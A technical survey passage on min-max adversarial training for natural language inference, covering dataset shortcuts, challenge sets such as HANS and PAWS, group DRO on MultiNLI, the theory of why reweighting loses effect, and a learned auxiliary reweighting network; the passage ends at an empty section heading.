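# Min-max adversarial training for robust natural language inference

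## Natural language inference, shortcuts and training against a worst case

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. A system reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. Question answering and summarisation depend on such judgements, and before large language models became dominant, researchers treated NLI as one of the main tests of whether a model understands sentences.

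Min-max adversarial training methods aim to make NLI models perform well on data unlike their training data. Ordinary training lowers a model's average error on a fixed set of examples. Min-max training adds an adversary that changes the training problem to raise the model's error, within limits set by the designer. The model then learns to lower its error on the changed problem, and the two steps alternate. The methods differ mainly in what the adversary may change. They all address the same problem, which is that NLI models with high test scores often get those scores by relying on superficial cues, and fail when the cues don't predict the correct label.

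### The task and its ordinary objective

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write three new sentences, one for each label. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". "There are animals outdoors" must then be true, so its label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, but the caption doesn't mention a stick, so the label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

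That last label assumes that both sentences describe the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they are about the same boat; otherwise the pair is neutral. NLI labels are based on the judgements of ordinary readers, and readers differ. When Bowman and colleagues collected five judgements per pair for a tenth of their data, all five agreed on only 58% of the pairs. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 supposed errors by Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B on a standard NLI test and found some ambiguity in every one. One-point differences between high scores therefore deserve little weight.

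The standard neural model, as *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (2018) describes it, computes three scores for a pair and converts them with a softmax function into three probabilities that add up to one. Write θ for the model's parameters, xᵢ for the i-th pair, yᵢ for its correct label and N for the number of pairs. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train, looks for

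$$\min_\theta \; \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_N}{N}, \qquad \ell_i = \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) = -\ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.95 to entailment, 0.03 to neutral and 0.02 to contradiction. If entailment is correct, the loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If contradiction is correct, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.91, some 76 times as much. Equal probabilities for the three labels would give a loss of about 1.10 whichever label is correct. A confident mistake therefore produces a large loss, but ERM averages the loss over all N examples, so a mistake that the model makes only on a rare kind of example adds little to the average.

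### Word overlap and give-away words

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Word overlap is a well-studied example. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this right just by checking that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The same check wrongly predicts entailment when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

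*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), the source of this example, counts how often the overlap rule works in MNLI, a training set of 392,702 pairs. The rule applies to 2,419 pairs, of which 2,158 support it and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time where it applies. Suppose a model follows the rule and gets all 261 exceptions wrong at a loss of 3.91 each. Together they add 0.0026 to the average loss, which is what ERM minimizes, so training does almost nothing to correct them. The exceptions are also weaker evidence against the rule than their number suggests, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. A model can get those right by learning a second shortcut, based on negation, while keeping the overlap rule.

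BERT, Google's pre-trained language model and the starting point for many NLI experiments, scored 84% on MNLI after training on it. It scored 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", where the answer is not entailment. McCoy and colleagues lean towards blaming the data rather than the model, since other work had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects well enough to get verb agreement right. They think MNLI's examples had not shown that the distinction matters for inference. When they added 30,000 training examples built like their test cases, BERT did very well on those cases and lost no accuracy on MNLI. If they are right, changing which examples count in training might fix such failures without changing the architecture.

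Other shortcuts need only the hypothesis. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that never saw a premise. It correctly labelled 67% of Bowman and colleagues' test set and about 53% of MNLI's, compared with roughly 35% for always guessing the most common label. It could do this because people who write hypotheses quickly fall into habits. They tend to contradict a caption with "nobody" or "no", write a neutral sentence by adding a purpose or an adjective, and write an entailed one by replacing a specific word with a general one. Some habits probably come straight from the instructions, since "outdoors" and "animal" are among the strongest signs of entailment and both occur in the sample answer about the dogs.

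Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not prevent hypothesis-only bias. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the same instructions, and classifiers that used only the resulting hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

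Easy examples are those that a shortcut labels correctly, and hard examples are those that it labels wrongly. Gururangan and colleagues split their test sets by whether the hypothesis-only classifier succeeded, and the best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of the caption data and 72.7% on the hard part. They warn against training only on hard examples, because shortcuts come from the proportions of labels in the data rather than from any single example. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for instance, would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and it would become a shortcut for ruling out contradiction.

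### The training sets and the tests built against them

The caption dataset of Bowman and colleagues is the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which has about 550,000 training pairs. Its captions describe concrete scenes in short sentences. To cover more varied language, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, also called MultiNLI, which draws on ten genres of American English. The training set covers five of them, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. The "matched" test set covers the same five genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

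Two more training sets come from related tasks. FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by rewording and altering facts from Wikipedia. The evidence either supports each claim, refutes it or is insufficient to decide. The full task includes finding the evidence, but NLI researchers usually skip that step and give the model the relevant sentences. QQP contains more than 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, each labelled as a paraphrase or not.

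Test data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution. In out-of-distribution test data, the links between features and labels seen in training no longer hold. Three test sets were built this way, each for one of these training sets.

HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, contains 30,000 template-built pairs with high word overlap, half of them entailment and half not. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced Symmetric in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, where they found that BERT could correctly label 61.7% of FEVER claims without any evidence. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second pair with the same label about a contrary fact, then swapped the evidence between the two pairs to get two more with the opposite label. Each claim therefore appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a model can't infer the label from the claim alone. BERT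 scored 86.2% on the supported and refuted claims of FEVER and 58.3% on the newly written pairs.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests paraphrase detection by swapping words to make pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". BERT scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from QQP questions.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built ANLI, presented in *Adversarial NLI*, over three rounds. In each round, they paid people to write hypotheses until a model gave the wrong label, and had others check the intended label. They then trained a stronger model on the results for the next round. The test sets contain only checked examples that a model got wrong.

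| Test set | Usual training set | Shortcut that fails | Score from one fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | MNLI | high overlap means entailment | 50% |
| Symmetric | FEVER | the claim gives away the label | 50% |
| PAWS (Quora part) | QQP | high overlap means paraphrase | about 31% for "paraphrase", 69% for "not a paraphrase" |
| ANLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and earlier rounds | whatever fooled the model of that round | 33% |

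The last column is important for interpreting the results. A model that rises from 33% to 55% on PAWS has moved far from labelling every pair a paraphrase, but it would still score higher by labelling every pair a non-paraphrase.

Scale has also raised these scores. The best model of Nie and colleagues reached 55.1% on ANLI. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues found that large models scored close to 70% on its hardest round, and *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports 77.9% over all three rounds for one hosted model. Much of the min-max work on NLI uses far smaller models. For instance, *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training* (Korakakis and Vlachos, 2023) used no model with more than 355 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

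### The min-max objective

In its general form the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; L(\theta, a)$$

In the inner step, the adversary picks the option a that maximizes the current model's loss L, from a set 𝒜 that the designer has fixed. The outer step then updates θ to reduce this worst-case loss. ERM is the special case in which the adversary's only option is to weight the original examples equally.

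If nine of ten training pairs have a loss of 0.05 and the tenth has a loss of 3.91, ERM minimises their average, 0.44. In min-max training, an adversary chooses the weights, which must add up to one. If no pair can have a weight above 0.2, twice its equal share, the adversary gives the high-loss pair the full 0.2 and the loss becomes 0.82. The limits on the adversary matter as much as the maximisation. Without the cap, it would put all the weight on the high-loss pair, and the loss would be 3.91. If that pair were mislabelled, the model would then be training only on an annotator's mistake.

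Researchers in NLI have used five main choice sets:

- Group weights. The designer sorts the training examples into groups beforehand, for instance by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation, and the adversary shifts weight towards the group with the highest loss.
- Example weights. A small second network, the auxiliary, gives each training example its own weight, and the NLI model, the learner, minimises the weighted loss. Korakakis and Vlachos use this form, which needs no groups.
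- A classifier's parameters. The adversary learns to guess the label from the model's encoding of the hypothesis alone, while the encoder learns to defeat it, as in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019).
- Embedding changes. Models represent words as vectors, called embeddings, and the adversary adds a small vector to them, up to a fixed length.
- New examples. A person or a program writes or selects pairs that the current model gets wrong. The rounds of ANLI are the best-known case.

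Weights only change the emphasis on pairs already in the training set. If the set has 261 exceptions to the overlap rule, and half of them fit a shortcut about negation, reweighting can't add better ones. New examples can, but each one must be written and checked. Small embedding changes take little compute, but the method normally assumes that they leave the correct label unchanged, so it trains the model to keep its answer the same and not to change it when the label changes. In every case, a low min-max loss means that the loss is low for every option in the choice set. Experiments are needed to show whether it helps with anything else.

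### Three properties under one name, and transfer

"Robust" can mean that a model stays accurate where a shortcut fails, which HANS, Symmetric and PAWS measure. It can also mean that the prediction stays the same when an edit preserves the meaning, or that the model responds correctly to an edit that changes the meaning. *Adversarial testing* (Potts, 2020) collects short examples of both kinds of edit from earlier work. Changing "very sad" to "very unhappy" in a description of a crying girl should leave the label unchanged. If the premise says a couple is enjoying wine, changing the hypothesis from "A couple drinking wine" to "A couple drinking champagne" should change the label from entailment to neutral.

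A model can be perfectly stable and still fail to respond. In another of Potts's examples, the premise "A woman is pulling a child on a sled in the snow" entails the hypothesis "A child is sitting on a sled in the snow". A model that answers entailment whenever most words of the hypothesis occur in the premise would label this pair correctly.

| Premise | Correct label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
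| A woman is pulling a child on a sled in the snow. | entailment | entailment |
| In the snow, a woman is pulling a child on a sled. | entailment | entailment |
| A child is pulling a woman on a sled in the snow. | neutral | entailment |

Reordering the premise does not change the model's answer, so the model gets a perfect score on a stability test. Swapping the woman and the child does not change the answer either, though it should. Real models have this weakness too. *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel, 2018) found three SNLI models insensitive to some small edits that alter the meaning.

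Training a model to keep its answers stable can make it more likely to keep an answer that should change. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a model fickle if it changes its answer when it should not, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when it should not. In their experiments on NLI and paraphrase, standard adversarial training against fickleness could leave models more open to obstinate errors. Anyone reporting a robustness gain therefore has to specify which kind of error it concerns. A shared task on clinical trial reports uses separate scores, with consistency measuring whether a model keeps its answer when it should and faithfulness measuring whether it changes its answer when it should.

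A gain against one kind of change transfers if it also appears on another kind of change, another dataset or another task. Checking for transfer requires comparing the model's score on the new test with the score of the same model trained with ERM, because scores drop across datasets anyway. Williams and colleagues trained a model on MNLI that scored 72.3% on MNLI's matched test set but 60.7% on SNLI. The same architecture scored 86.7% on SNLI when trained on SNLI.

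McCoy and colleagues added examples to BERT's training data without using an adversary, and the benefits transferred unevenly. BERT improved on an outside dataset of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), dramatically for short sentences and modestly for long ones. McCoy and colleagues also withheld some sentence types from the added data and tested BERT on them. It did well on withheld sentences that open with an adverb such as "certainly" or "probably", but scored 0% on withheld passive sentences whose correct label was entailment. The added data still contained many passives with the opposite label, and BERT had apparently learned that a passive premise means no entailment.

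## Worst-group training on MultiNLI

The simplest min-max method for NLI is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), in which the adversary controls only the group weights. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested it on MNLI in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using groups based on negation words. Group DRO raised BERT's worst-group accuracy over ERM by about 12 percentage points when they stopped training early, but by less than one point when they trained until BERT fitted almost every example. Theoretical work helps to explain the difference, and it matters for every reweighting method.

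### The objective and the weight update

Suppose the designer has formed m groups, and write L_g(θ) for the average loss on the training examples in group g. Group DRO minimises the largest of these averages:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1$$

The two forms are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and the adversary can reach that term by putting all the weight on the worst group.

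An adversary that jumped to the worst group at every step would make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore shift the weights gradually, multiplying each one by a factor that grows with the group's loss and then rescaling so that they add up to one:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h \, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The step size η controls how fast the group weights change. For example, if three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 and equal starting weights, an update with a step size of 1 multiplies their weights by 1.22, 1.49 and 3.32. Normalizing gives new weights of about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.55, which raises the weighted loss from 0.60 to 0.80. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75. In practice, training also updates the model between weight updates, which tends to lower the loss of the heavily weighted group and slow the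 growth of its weight. Step sizes are also usually smaller. With a step size of 0.1, the first update would give weights of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35.

The algorithm estimates the losses from small batches, and each example changes the model in proportion to its group's weight. The algorithm adds less than 5% to the training time. Sagawa and colleagues proved that it converges if the loss is convex in the parameters, but a neural network's loss isn't, so the proof doesn't cover BERT.

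### Six groups and two lengths of training

Sagawa and colleagues divided MNLI by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the number of training pairs in each group:

| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
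| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

Only 7% of the hypotheses contain one of the four negation words, but 76% of those are contradictions. If the two entailment groups have equal weight, each of the 1,521 pairs with a negation word counts about 44 times as much as each of the 67,376 pairs without one. Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and kept 20% for validation and 30% for testing, so that even the rare groups had enough test pairs for a reliable score. This left 206,175 pairs for training, roughly half of MNLI's usual training set.

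They trained BERT for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and, separately, for the usual three. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the six groups.

| Training | Objective | Average, training data | Worst group, training data | Average, test data | Worst group, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | ERM | 99.9% | 99.9% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| 20 epochs | group DRO | 99.3% | 99.0% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
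| 3 epochs | ERM | 91.5% | 78.6% | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| 3 epochs | group DRO | 86.1% | 83.3% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Early stopping had almost no effect on ERM, so the gain depends on combining it with the robust objective. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Group DRO's advantage on the worst group was 11.7 points on the test data but 4.7 points on the training data, so most of the benefit came from a smaller drop between training and test.

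Sagawa and colleagues also tried a stronger L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters by adding a multiple of their squared size to the loss. It greatly improved group DRO on two image datasets. On MNLI they tried seven strengths, and BERT's worst-group accuracy stayed the same or fell. The evidence for NLI therefore favours early stopping, not regularisation in general.

A simpler method is to fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. In a separate comparison, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO, with standard deviations of about 1.5 points. Fixed weights keep emphasising a rare group even after the model has learned it, at the expense of the others, while group DRO shifts weight to whichever group has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues also showed that fixed weights can't always match group DRO's solution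 when the loss isn't convex. In their example with two data points, group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for every fixed weighting.

Idrissi and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with 50 hyperparameter settings per method and five runs of each. Group DRO reached 78.0% on the worst group, ERM 67.6% and equal group weights 69.6%. On three other datasets, equal weights or equal group sizes did about as well as group DRO. They suspect that MNLI is different because so few hypotheses contain a negation word. If so, balancing the groups completely is a larger correction than this mild shortcut needs. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, or 4%. BERT trained on those pairs still scored 68.9% on the worst group.

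These scores come from the same six groups that the adversary could reweight. They are evidence about negation, and neither experiment tested whether the gain carries over to word overlap or to HANS. However, the groups don't have to be exactly right for group DRO to help. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, a model can use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, group DRO still reached 78.9% on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

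### Why the weights can lose their effect

If a model has zero loss on every training example, any weighted average of those losses is also zero. The model then minimises both the ERM and group DRO objectives, and the adversary has no high-loss group to emphasise. Overparameterised models, which have far more parameters than training examples, can usually get close to zero loss on every example. BERT's training loss was effectively zero after 20 epochs.

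Many different models fit the training data, though, and the weights might still affect which of them training finds. A small example shows why this effect can fade. A classifier computes the score ax + b and predicts the common class if the score is positive. The common class has one example at x = 1, and the rare class has one at x = −1 with a weight of 44. With an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy once predictions are confident and correct, training minimises

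$$e^{-(a+b)} + 44\, e^{-(a-b)}$$

For a given a, the best b is −½ ln 44, or about −1.89, so the boundary between the classes is at x = 1.89/a. At a = 2 the boundary is at 0.95, which gives nearly all the space between the two examples to the rare class. But the loss keeps falling as a grows, and the boundary moves toward the midpoint, where it would be without any weights. It is at 0.095 when a = 20 and at 0.009 when a = 200.

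*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains the general case for linear classifiers. Giving an example a weight of 44 is like including 44 copies of it. Gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, and extra copies don't move that boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that this holds for weighted losses when the model can separate the classes.

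Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already observed the effect in real networks. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images labelled "dog". After 1,000 epochs, most of the weightings gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. This held even when they mislabelled 5% of the training images, because the network could still fit all of them. Their result applies to fixed class weights, long training and networks that separate the training data, with no L2 penalty. They measured how many examples a model assigns to each class, not whether it handles a shortcut correctly.

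Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training, which includes group DRO. Their simplest theorem covers a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples, where no training input is a weighted sum of the others. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. Only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every label, so if the training loss goes to zero, the model ends there whatever the weights were. For instance, if the only example has input (1, 1) and target 2, and the parameters start at (0, 0), every step moves them along the line through (1, 1). They end at (1, 1), and the example's weight affects only how quickly they get there.

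Zhai and colleagues assume a small learning rate and weights that converge to positive values to guarantee that the training loss goes to zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover an adversary that drives some group's weight to zero. They extend the result to extremely wide, fully connected networks trained indefinitely with squared loss. For wide networks with a classification loss, their result requires an L2 penalty weak enough that the model still fits the training data closely. A pre-trained BERT trained for three epochs with cross-entropy meets almost none of these conditions. The theorems make the 20-epoch result unsurprising, but they don't predict the result after three epochs.

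### When the adversary can reweight every example

A result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) does not require a very large model or long training. The adversary can weight each example separately, as long as the reweighted data stay within a fixed statistical distance of the original data.

Suppose first that the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and that the adversary can at most double the weight of an example. A classifier with 10% error then has a worst-case error of 20%, and one with 15% error has a worst-case error of 30%. The classifier with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, so optimising for the worst case selects the same classifier as ERM (unless the adversary can push the error to 100%).

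The result is weaker for the smoother losses used in training, such as cross-entropy. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, the robust objective has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With finite data and two classes, any point to which robust training can converge is also one to which ERM could converge with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. This second theorem applies to neural networks, but it doesn't imply that robust training returns the classifier ERM would find with the original loss. Hu and colleagues also warn that the steeper loss makes a model more sensitive to outliers.

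The first of these two results is less discouraging for NLI than it may seem. An ideal classifier for MNLI would also correctly label entailed hypotheses that contain "never". Models trained on limited data fall short of that ideal, but reweighting may still help them get closer.

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately. They propose making all examples in a group share one weight, as group DRO does, and none of their three theorems applies in that case. They tested this with linear models on eight datasets. On one of them, *adult*, they grouped the data by class and measured the error under the worst shift in class proportions. It was 30.4% for both ERM and the adversary with separate weights, and 19.1% for the adversary with group weights. Ordinary error rose from 15.3% with ERM to 18.7% with group weights. Methods that learn weights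 without groups, such as that of Korakakis and Vlachos, have to restrict the adversary in some other way.

### Stopping short of a perfect fit

Defenders of reweighting reply that the theorems of Zhai and colleagues describe the end of training, and that nobody has to train that long. In the two-point example, an L2 penalty or early stopping that keeps a at 2 would leave the boundary at 0.95. The theory partly supports this reply. Zhai and colleagues proved that an L2 penalty can make a reweighted model differ much from the ERM model only if the penalty is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

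*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examined the early phase of training directly. A small network was trained on images of four digits, with 100 images each for two of them and 10 each for the other two. With ordinary training, the network began to tell the two rare digits apart only around step 183. With reweighting, it was learning all four at a similar pace by step 70. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training end at the same point, and reweighting only makes the network learn the rare classes sooner.

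The best evidence for NLI is the MNLI result itself, which two groups of researchers obtained separately. The best group DRO runs of Idrissi and colleagues stopped after about five epochs, so the gain doesn't depend on stopping at exactly three. Across their four datasets, removing early stopping and strong L2-style regularisation lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 10.3 points for group DRO and 9.4 points for ERM, so much of group DRO's loss may have little to do with the adversary's weights. The drop was only 1.5 points when models were trained on groups cut to equal size. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, likewise found that removing examples from the large groups worked in overparameterised models where extra weight on the small groups failed. Removing examples can move the decision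 boundary even when the model fits all the remaining ones.

Early stopping also requires a rule for when to stop. Idrissi and colleagues chose the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels for that data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, group DRO lost 14.9 points on average over the four datasets. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained BERT to completion on online comments, with extra weight on the rarer class. Worst-group accuracy collapsed during training, and well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent this. They left MNLI out of the test because its three labels are already equally common.

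Another approach is to change the loss. Wang and colleagues blame the exponential tail of cross-entropy, which makes the loss on confident correct answers shrink so fast that multiplying it by a constant weight hardly matters. When they used a loss that falls more slowly, the weights kept their effect even after the model fit the training data perfectly. Their loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9 points, but they tested it only on images.

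*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that they improved accuracy on rare subgroups under some kinds of distribution shift but not others.

### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

Weights are probably still useful with only a few thousand examples, even though a large model can fit that many easily. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT on a small paraphrase dataset, and with the more extreme weights the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. People normally fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, when weights still have a clear effect.

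Sagawa and colleagues' closest experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 bird photographs in which the background is the shortcut. The smallest group has 56 images. Even with a perfect fit to the training data, group DRO scored 76.9% on the worst group, compared with 60.0% for ERM. The network used a weak L2 penalty and batch normalisation, which rescales its internal values. According to Byrd and Lipton, both can preserve some of the effect of weights. With a strong L2 penalty, group DRO reached 84.6%. It reached 90.5% when Sagawa and colleagues also added a term to each group's loss to allow for overfitting. The term is larger for smaller groups. They didn't try this term on MNLI.

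Worst-group training can also overfit small groups. If a dataset of 2,000 pairs had the same proportions as MNLI, only about 15 pairs would be entailments with a negation word. A model could memorise all 15, and giving them extra weight would make this more likely. A validation group of 15 pairs would be a poor guide to when to stop training, since a single pair would change its accuracy by almost 7 points.

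Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how much weight a rare class needs when only the last layer of a network is retrained. Their formula assumes two classes, squared loss and normally distributed features. Write π for the rare class's share of the data and δ for the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight that gives both classes the same error is

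$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the usual weight is 4, the ratio of the class sizes. With one feature for every five examples, the formula gives 7. Once δ, the number of features per example, reaches twice the rare class's share of the data, no finite weight can equalise the errors. The last layer of BERT's base model receives 768 features, so with 2,000 examples δ is 0.384, and reweighting could equalise the errors only if the rare class made up more than about 19% of the data.

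## A second network that reweights MNLI, FEVER and QQP

Group DRO needs someone to sort the training pairs into groups, which usually requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Korakakis and Vlachos replaced the groups with a second, much smaller neural network, which takes each training pair and its label as input and sets the pair's weight. BERT trained with these weights scored higher than BERT trained with ERM, by 10.2 points on HANS, 7.4 on Symmetric and 17.7 on PAWS. On five of seven broader NLI test sets, accuracy changed by less than a point.

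These gains depend on what stops the auxiliary network from optimising the objective perfectly. With perfect optimisation, it would either reproduce ERM or concentrate its weight on the worst pair in each batch.

### The learner, the auxiliary and their updates

Write $f_\theta$ for the learner, which is BERT's base model, and $g_\phi$ for the auxiliary, whose parameters are φ. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_\phi \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_\phi(x_i, y_i)\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i), \qquad 0 \le g_\phi(x_i, y_i) \le 1$$

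The auxiliary raises the weighted loss by changing the weights, and the learner lowers it by improving its predictions.

The auxiliary has three layers and ends in a sigmoid function, which keeps its output between 0 and 1. Its input is an average of GloVe vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of 300 numbers. Averaging discards word order, so "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" give it the same input. If it receives separate averages for premise and hypothesis, it can still detect that they share most of their words. High overlap makes an example easy if the label is entailment and hard if it is non-entailment.

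Training runs as follows:

1. Train the learner with ERM for three epochs.
2. Draw a batch of 32 training pairs.
3. Let the auxiliary produce a number for each pair. Divide these numbers by their average, so that they have a mean of 1, and add 1 to each. The results are the weights.
4. Let the learner predict the labels, and compute the loss on each pair.
5. Update the learner to lower the weighted sum of the losses.
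6. Update the auxiliary to raise that sum, and go back to step 2.

The learner picks up the shortcuts during the three epochs of ERM, after which the hard examples can be identified by their high loss. Korakakis and Vlachos checked this by sorting MNLI pairs by hand. Non-entailments with high word overlap dominated the high-loss pairs, while entailments with high overlap mostly had low losses. The method can therefore find exceptions to a shortcut without anyone specifying the shortcut in advance.

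Korakakis and Vlachos trained for ten epochs and averaged their main results over five runs. Both networks used Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales its steps, so doubling every example's weight would change little, and what matters is the ratio between weights. The learner works alone at test time. The auxiliary also adds little training time. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) needed five hours on MNLI with the min-max method and four with ERM.

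### What the objective rewards

Cross-entropy loss is never negative, so raising the weight on a pair never lowers the weighted sum. If the auxiliary can assign any weights between 0 and 1, it maximizes the sum by giving every pair a weight of 1. The weighted sum then equals the ordinary total loss, and training reduces to ERM.

Normalisation changes the auxiliary's best choice because the weights must average 1 within a batch, so extra weight for one pair has to come from the others. The weighted loss is then highest when the pair with the highest loss gets all the weight. In a batch of 32, that pair would have a weight of 32 and the other 31 would have none.

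The added constant softens this. Write sᵢ for the auxiliary's output on pair i, and n for the batch size. Then

$$w_i = 1 + \frac{n\, s_i}{\sum_j s_j}, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell_i \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}\, \ell_i$$

The first term on the right is the batch's ERM loss, and the second is a weighted average of the batch's losses, with weights controlled by the auxiliary. The final weights average 2, and half of the total weight is always split equally among the pairs. A perfect auxiliary would raise the second term to the highest loss in the batch, so the learner would minimise the average loss plus the maximum loss.

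If a batch has four pairs with losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, the normalised weights might be 0.4 for each easy pair and 2.8 for the hard one. Adding 1 to each weight gives 1.4 and 3.8.

| Pair | Loss | Share under ERM | Final weight | Weighted loss | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three easy pairs | 0.2 | 10% | 1.4 | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| The hard pair | 1.4 | 70% | 3.8 | 5.32 | 86% |

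These shares slightly overstate the hard pair's influence, because a gradient step depends on the slope of the loss, not its size. For cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the correct label's score is one minus that label's probability, which is 0.18 for an easy pair and 0.75 for the hard one. By that measure, reweighting raises the hard pair's share from 58% to 79%. A perfect auxiliary would assign final weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5, and the hard pair would account for 92% of the loss.

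The arithmetic is the same whatever the reason for the fourth pair's high loss, so a mislabelled pair with a loss of 1.4 would also get a weight of 3.8.

The auxiliary's limited capacity offers some protection against scattered annotation errors. A small network that sees only averaged word vectors and a label can't easily raise the weight of one pair without also raising the weights of similar pairs. It therefore tends to pick out whole regions of the data, which work like the groups in group DRO but aren't defined in advance. The adversary that Hu and colleagues studied could weight each example separately, and it brought little improvement.

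### Earlier adversaries that learned weights

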